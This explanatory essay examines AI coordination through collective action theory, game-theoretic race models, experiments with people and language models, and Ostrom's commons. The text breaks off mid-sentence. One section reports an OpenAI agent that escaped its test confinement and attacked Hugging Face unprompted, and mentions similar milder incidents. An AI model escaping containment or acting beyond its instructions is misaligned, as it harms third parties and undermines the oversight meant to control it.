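# Can humanity jointly manage powerful AI, and what does the record of democratic institutions suggest?

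## What would it mean to manage powerful AI together?

Coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people who build AI, govern it and live with it make joint decisions about its development and keep to them. The largest decisions concern transformative AI, whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. In practice, most of the debate is about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few companies that build it. Some of these companies aim to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

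### Collective action problems

In a collective action problem, each party gains by acting one way, though all would be better off if all acted another way. For example, suppose twenty households in a block of flats split one gas bill equally. A household that turns up its thermostat adds €20 a month to the bill but pays only €1 of it. It values the extra warmth at €5, so it comes out €4 ahead. The same is true for every other household. But when all twenty turn up the heat, each pays an extra €20 for warmth it values at €5, and ends up €15 worse off.

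The €19 that the neighbours pay is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in choosing it. If the residents agree to keep their thermostats low and one household quietly turns its own back up, that household is free riding, which means it benefits from what others contribute without contributing itself. Individual meters would solve the problem because each household would then pay for its own heat.

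A frontier AI company is in a similar position. If it delays a model by three months to make it safer, it bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower risk. If it hurries, it keeps the profit, but everyone shares the danger. Much of the debate about AI is over whether laws, audits or treaties could serve the same purpose as the meter.

Some shared decisions are easier than managing powerful AI together. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) summarises a review of the field that De Neufville wrote with Seth Baum. They separated coordination problems, such as settling on a common technical platform, from competitive situations, such as a race to build a technology first. Each party's interest mostly matches the group's in a coordination problem, but the two diverge in a race. It also matters whether a good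 can be restricted to the people who paid for it. A software subscription can be, but protection from an AI catastrophe can't, so the temptation to free ride on that protection is strong. De Neufville and Baum also asked how many parties have to contribute, since one actor can supply some goods alone and others need many contributors.

### Who would have to agree

A small group of companies is at the centre of frontier AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement whose senior signatories come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. China has its own leading developers. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, lists Nvidia and TSMC as suppliers of chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers of the data centres in which models run. Nearly all the companies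 that shape frontier AI are in the United States or China, so those two governments matter more than any others. The European Union and the middle powers have less leverage, and many poorer countries depend on the United States and China for access to the technology. The public in each country would live with the results and, in democracies, chooses the government.

These parties can act together at three levels. Companies can make commitments to each other, a state can bind the companies on its territory by law, and states can make agreements among themselves. Each level depends on the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies in democracies are legally difficult and would need government support. A national law can stop free riding among the companies it covers, but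 it does not bind foreign competitors. A treaty is worth little unless each state that signs it can make its own companies comply.

### What they might agree on

Possible agreements range from light to very demanding. The lightest is to share information about incidents and how quickly capabilities are growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that AI companies should be legally required to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Even sharing information has drawbacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside in autumn 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.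 That may well be true, but a company worried about a dangerous race would make the same redactions as one that only wanted to protect its lead, and outsiders could not tell which they were dealing with.

Common tests go a step further. The parties agree on what to measure and how, so that results from different companies can be compared. This is close to a pure coordination problem, since nearly everyone gains from having the same tests, although a company may still prefer tests that favor its own models.

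Audits require more, because outsiders do the checking. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would be independent but have continuing, employee-like access to a company, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff this kind of access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that such access still depends on company policy, which makes the evaluators much less independent than bank examiners.

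Pacing is more demanding than audits. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked in July 2026 for the tools to make pacing possible, and Amodei called for pacing itself in September. The most demanding step is a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development.

Each party gives up more as the steps rise, from a little secrecy at the bottom to the hope of winning at the top. The higher steps also depend more on everyone joining. Three companies that exchange incident reports learn from each other even if a fourth refuses to take part. If the same three stopped training new models, the fourth would take the lead. Before stopping, they would want the fourth company to join and a way to verify that everyone was keeping the agreement.

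So whether we can coordinate may depend on the step, and on whether the coordination is national or international. An American law could require an American company to admit auditors. The same audit would be harder to arrange between states. Chatham House judged that China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone can consistently believe that a worldwide moratorium is hopeless and that national audits will work.

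### Why the question became pressing in 2026

People proposed pausing AI development as early as 2023. Amodei thought this made little sense then, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He gave two reasons for changing his mind by September 2026. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and AI agents had acted outside their instructions in a serious incident.

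The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the horizon on its tasks, most of them in software, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

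Outside analysts re-examined the measure that autumn. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Above half an hour, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so the finding affects how one reads the early years of the trend more than the recent ones. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling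 time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, but this possible bias remains untested.

It is harder to tell whether the tasks resemble real work. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's horizon is the task length at which agents succeed half the time, so the horizon on OpenAI's own work would be roughly two to four hours, far short of 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at a stricter standard of 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. He is persuasive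 that the forecasts overstate what AI can do now, but OpenAI's agents also improved quickly in the same data. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Faster models do not necessarily lead to faster research, and the evidence on this is thinner. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the speed-up due to the use of AI. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI used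 a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. Most of the Anthropic evidence is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies' rates of progress differ or only their measurements do.

The incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models run as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how an agent escaped the confinement meant to keep the test off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's later technical report: the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between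 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

The damage was small. OpenAI said the breach had not touched its customers' data or its products, and that the models were running with weaker safeguards than usual. Amodei nevertheless took it as a warning to the whole industry. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. Many people dispute that forecast. The externality is easier to establish, since Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test and still had to deal with the break-in.

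### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists think that rivalry and weak institutions put any serious agreement out of reach. Chatham House, in an analysis that predates the Hugging Face incident, called cooperation on AI "near impossible". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Both it and China believe that winning the race for advanced AI would bring an advantage no rival could match. Middle powers want access to the technology more than they want strict rules for it, and international bodies cannot enforce much against either country. Companies also far outspend regulators. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major companies spend in a week. On this view, strong rules will probably come only after a crisis, once doing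 nothing is clearly worse than cooperating.

Optimists begin with the small number of companies and a fear that these competitors share. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge, so that each company would know that the others also saw a possible need for coordination. Amodei argued that the steps need not come in strict order, that a company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone, and that even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. By November, Mother Jones reported,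 requirements for independent audits were slowly taking shape in state laws, in agreements with the White House and in Congress. But a collective action problem starts with people wanting the same result, just as all twenty households in the block of flats want a lower bill. METR estimated that in October 2026, the month after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace.

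## Is AI development a race that no one can afford to leave?

A company can sincerely call for a slowdown and speed up in the same month, because it may want everyone to slow down but expect to lose by slowing down alone. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher writes that many students who first grasp the case for an AI catastrophe ask why anyone is still building the technology. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, somebody else will. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that answer holds.

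### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In it, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal earns a suspect a lighter sentence whatever the other does. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent. This outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) because neither suspect can do better by changing only their own choice.

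In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, and both hunters prefer the first. Neither would gain by deserting a partner who sticks with the stag, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the partner will do.

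The difference affects what an agreement needs in order to hold. In a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties, because each party gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the other party is keeping it is enough.

It is hard to tell from public statements which game AI companies are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Players in either game would say this, because in both, everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in what a company would do once its rivals had stopped.

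### A worked example

An invented example shows how changing a single number can turn one game into the other. Two equal rivals each choose to race or to pause. Winning alone is worth 1. Each racer adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe in which each rival loses C, so C = 2 means a loss twice as large as the prize.

If both pause, there is no risk and each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, and gets 0.85 − 0.15C. The one that pauses wins nothing but shares the risk, so it gets −0.15C. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and each then has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0.361 − 0.2775C.

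If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which is true for C below about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than −0.15C, which is true for C below about 2.83.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
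| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pausing always pays |

When C is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival does better to race whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause. Between 2.33 and 2.83 it is a stag hunt, and above 2.83 each rival does better to pause even if the other races. Within the stag hunt, the trust needed for a pause falls quickly as C rises. At C = 2.4, a rival should pause only if it is at least 85% sure that the other will, compared with 63% at 2.5 and only 6% at 2.8.

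The range for the stag hunt is narrow because stopping alone is assumed to remove nearly half of the danger. When one of two racers stops, the chance of catastrophe falls from 27.75% to 15%. If one racer were enough to create the full danger, stopping alone would remove none of it, and pausing while the other raced would never be worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between the published models comes from different assumptions about how much safer everyone becomes when one party stops and the other doesn't.

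### Models in which each side chooses once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. According to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), competition pushes the teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely. More teams also make matters worse. The model was influential, but its teams choose only once, so they can't react to what a rival does.

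Abraham and colleagues built a simple model of two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

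A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, joint caution is stable and the game is a stag hunt. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second and that acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain is then 2, so joint caution is stable if c is above 2.

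In this model, both countries suffer the whole of c if even one accelerates, so a country never gains by being cautious while its rival accelerates. Joint acceleration therefore stays stable however dangerous it is.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because each side can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. The threat doesn't work if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so neither side has a reason to cooperate in it, or in the round before, and so on back to the first. When the end is unknown, cooperation can last if both sides care enough about the future. But AGI ends the game, so cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This is discouraging, because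 the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI comes to seem closer.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The case for the United States racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, the race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. In the worked example, this means that anyone who believes in the prize should also believe that C is large. The argument works against someone who accepts both assumptions and all three dangers, but a government that believes in the military advantage and doubts the dangers is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

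Roussel and colleagues asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model each of two states races or pauses, and the result depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything
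- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence

These variables place the states in one of four strategic worlds. In "Safe Harmony", the harm from a catastrophe would be so great that both pause. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is that both race, and this happens most easily when the two are nearly level. "Trust" is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races for its small chance of overtaking.

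The formulas in their appendix show how large the Trust world can be. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), a joint pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning. A joint race also remains stable until the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The stag hunt covers a much wider range than in the worked example because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and a state that races against a pauser will probably win. One side's pause therefore lowers the total risk only from 15% to about 12%.

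The 15% is itself a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, which would move the world towards Trust. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence of how Washington and Beijing weigh a catastrophe against losing the race, which is the quantity in the model.

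### A model in which companies can watch and respond

A real company can slow down, see what its competitors do and speed up again. The economists Fudenberg and Koh modeled this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026. They asked when companies that care only about profit would pace AI development without a government forcing them to.

In the model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing at full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that may grow with the distance above the threshold. Disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

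Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of exp(αA − βB). Each unit of its own progress raises its profits by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by a smaller proportion β. If both advance by one unit, its profits rise by a proportion α − β.

Now suppose that the companies are level and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ per year. They can both pace at speed g, which keeps them on the threshold and out of danger. Their profits then grow by g(α − β) a year. With future profits discounted at a rate r, each unit of today's profit is worth

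1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they both race, profits grow faster, at α − β a year, but the hazard works like an extra discount on the future. Each unit of today's profit is then worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Whatever the discount rate, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If safety advances at half the top speed of development (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2% a year. Racing would add two percentage points to yearly profit growth, which isn't worth a yearly chance of more than 2% of losing everything.

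That calculation compares two joint outcomes, and it doesn't by itself show what companies would do. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the same line is also where pacing becomes stable. Racing, however, remains stable up to a higher line, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the higher line is at 5% a year, and there are three regions:

- With a hazard below 2% a year, racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
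- Between 2% and 5%, both are stable. Both companies prefer pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race.
- Above 5%, pacing is stable and endless racing is not.

When the hazard changes with distance above the threshold, the same lines apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same.

The middle region is a stag hunt, and its width depends on β, which measures how much a rival's progress harms a company. If both companies slow down, each loses some growth but suffers less of that harm, whereas a leader that slows down alone only loses growth. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead tries pacing against a rival that never stops racing. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but a company that cares only about profit will still race to avoid that loss.

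Faster progress on safety and more patient companies both favour pacing. So does starting early, because a pause doesn't remove the danger from AI systems already above the threshold, and the companies have to wait for safety to catch up. If the systems are only slightly above it, the wait is worthwhile. If they are far above it, the companies in the model keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. A slowdown that would have held if the companies had started early may therefore be impossible to sustain later.

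Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a company's new models stay secret for a time L before release. A company that breaks the agreement can then race for that long before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't erase. Above the higher line, pacing can survive any delay, but in the middle region it holds only if L is below a limit. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that limit at nearly five years if the hazard is 3% a year, but only about ten months if it is 2.2%. They suggest that embedded evaluators could help by making internal progress visible sooner.

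This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that knowing more about a rival makes disaster more likely. The results probably differ because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams choose only once. They can use information to work out how much safety they must sacrifice to win, but they can't respond if a rival speeds up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can.

Even then, more transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which a company that stops can never start again, and each company suspects that its rival may be of a kind that never stops. If trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. If trust is high, two sensible companies almost never race forever. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. In this middle range, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because a company loses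 less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so each is tempted to free ride on the other's caution. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

Nobody can measure g or λ today, so we can't tell which region of the model we are in. The two companies' interests can also be far from everyone else's. With a hazard of 1.9% a year, the chance of disaster over twenty years would be nearly one in three, but both companies would still rather race. If a disaster also harmed the public, the public would have good reason to object. The companies would have no reason to make even a perfect agreement, so the possibility of one would not protect the public.

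### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much more pessimistic result with a model that first appeared in December 2025. In it, two rivals are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The winner takes nearly everything, but both suffer the catastrophe if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

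Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and C the cost of a catastrophe. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I
- follower: −(1 − π)C

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large C is. If V = 1, π = 0.85, I = 0.1 and C = 6, the leader can expect to lose 0.15 and the follower 0.90, so each rushes to lead even though the leader also expects a loss. If C doubles to 12, both expect to lose far more, but leading is still better by 0.75.

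Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because greater damage lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making anyone less willing to deploy. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

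In the worked example, a C of 6 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. Tan's rivals face the same 15% risk but deploy anyway, because a company that deploys first replaces its rival's 15% risk with its own instead of adding to it. This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't, so waiting can't lower the risk. Tan states this openly, explaining that Abraham and colleagues modelled countries choosing whether to start a race, whereas Tan's model begins once the race is under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. In Tan's set-up, more time for safety research makes AGI safer, so two rivals who both waited could both be better off, but the comparison between leading and following leaves out that possibility. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can reach that outcome because each can see the other slow down and respond.

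The two models may describe different stages of a race. As long as companies keep releasing AI models and can see roughly what their competitors have, they can respond when one of them slows down. Tan's assumptions better fit a final stage in which a single secret deployment decides the race. Tan points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, which is what Tan's model predicts. But the same would have happened if the companies simply thought the warnings were exaggerated.

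Changing the payoffs can eliminate the suicide region. If the leader would owe damages for a catastrophe on top of its own losses, C no longer cancels out. Sharing the prize also works, since nobody needs to rush if the follower gets nearly half. Both remedies need somebody to collect the money, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to do it. Tan therefore relies on the threat of liability to deter companies beforehand.

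### Experiments with people and language models

All these models assume that the players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually play. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played the part of a company in a race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also earned the player more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

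The data did not support the predictions the two researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe just as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices. The rules may explain part of this. Over nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group.

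A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han stress that they found these patterns by exploring the data and that they don't establish cause and effect.

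In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models through the same race. They took 60 records of play from each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 people. The people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% to 83%:

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
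| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People also varied far more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues compared the records with eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. GPT-5.4-nano closely matched the human average, but more than half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

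It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In further tests, its choices changed with the story around the game, although the rules stayed the same. Results like these make language models poor stand-ins for people in research on AI races. They also show that payoffs alone don't determine how a race goes, since every player faced the same payoffs.

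Neither experiment tests the central claim of the formal models. In both, a player's setback hurt only that player, so nobody could ruin a rival by being reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in every group. Pham and colleagues ran races among three to five language models, but Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew. Experiments on shared dangers come from the wider study of cooperation.

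### What the models leave out

Almost all of these models have two players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. Frontier AI has more companies than that, and extra players usually make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled competition in markets of different sizes. They found that companies in markets below a critical size can expect to gain from reaching AGI, while companies in larger markets race even though they can expect to lose by reaching it. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

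Having more players doesn't always prevent them from stopping, however. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result in *Racing to Ruin* for companies that can immediately see each other stop extends to any number of companies. Each company knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last one left will then want to stop too. The argument holds only if every company sees everything and trusts the others' judgement, and both become less likely as the number of companies grows.

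The models also treat a country as one person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues give the American electoral cycle as an example of what this misses. A government that wants to stay in power may choose what helps it at the next election over what serves the country in the long run. Domestic politics could make a government less willing to pause than its national interest implies, or more willing if voters are frightened. A government may also lose power before it can keep its promises.

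Perhaps the most serious omission is disagreement about the risk. Abraham and colleagues, like most of the others, assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards. Tan, however, considers rivals who each think they are the more careful one. Suppose a company believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.75. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 6, fear of it adds 6 × (0.85 − 0.75), or 0.6, to the company's incentive to go first.

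Disagreement about the size of the catastrophe also does damage, because the less worried rival decides whether there is a race. Suppose that in the worked example one rival puts C at 1 and the other at 2.5, and each knows what the other thinks. The less worried rival will race whatever happens. The more worried rival would have joined a pause, but it races too because it knows the other will. If the more worried rival puts C at 4 instead, it pauses alone, gives up the prize and still faces a 15% risk of catastrophe.

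## When do groups solve shared problems without a ruler?

An authority above both rivals could stop a race even if they disagreed about the danger. The United States and China have no such authority above them, and the companies within each country have one only if their government acts. But people have shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without a government running them. Social scientists have studied what the successful groups had in common and tried to recreate such sharing problems in the laboratory.

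### Small groups and repeated play

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people often fail to act on an interest they share. Whether a member acts depends on how its share of the benefit compares with the cost. Suppose a new safety test would cost €100 million to develop and save an industry €600 million, divided equally. With four companies, each would save €150 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the test alone. With sixty, each would save only €10 million, so none would pay for it alone. Large groups therefore need what Olson called selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or penalise those who don't.

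Frontier AI has few companies and each has a lot at stake, which favours cooperation, but most of the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe would go to people outside those companies. If the test saved the public €600 million but each of the four companies only €20 million, they wouldn't develop it even if they pooled their money. Small groups are also good at organising against everyone else, so a few companies can lobby against a regulation more easily than millions of people can lobby for it.

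Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, studied how cooperation can begin among players who care only about themselves. In the two tournaments described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Each player scored 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player scored nothing. With these scores, when both players use Tit for Tat, neither can gain by switching strategy as long as the chance of another round is at least two-thirds after each round.

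Even enemies can cooperate this way. Axelrod's best-known example is from the First World War, when soldiers in some trenches avoided killing the men opposite as long as those men did the same. But each side can respond to a betrayal only if it notices and survives it, and AI companies can't count on doing either.

### Ostrom's design principles

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Each herder bears only a fraction of the damage from adding an extra cow, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought that only private ownership or coercion could prevent this, though he wanted coercion that most people had agreed to.

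Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found many groups that had avoided the tragedy of the commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that Hardin's pasture has no rules and no limit on who can use it, whereas most real shared pastures belong to a community that makes its own rules.

One of the cases in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. According to Agrarian Trust's *Ostrom's Eight Design Principles for a Successfully Managed Commons*, the villagers have managed land in common since the 15th century and kept careful records of how they divide it. Ostrom describes a rule from 1517 that no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone could count cows. A local official fined anyone who broke it and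 kept half the money.

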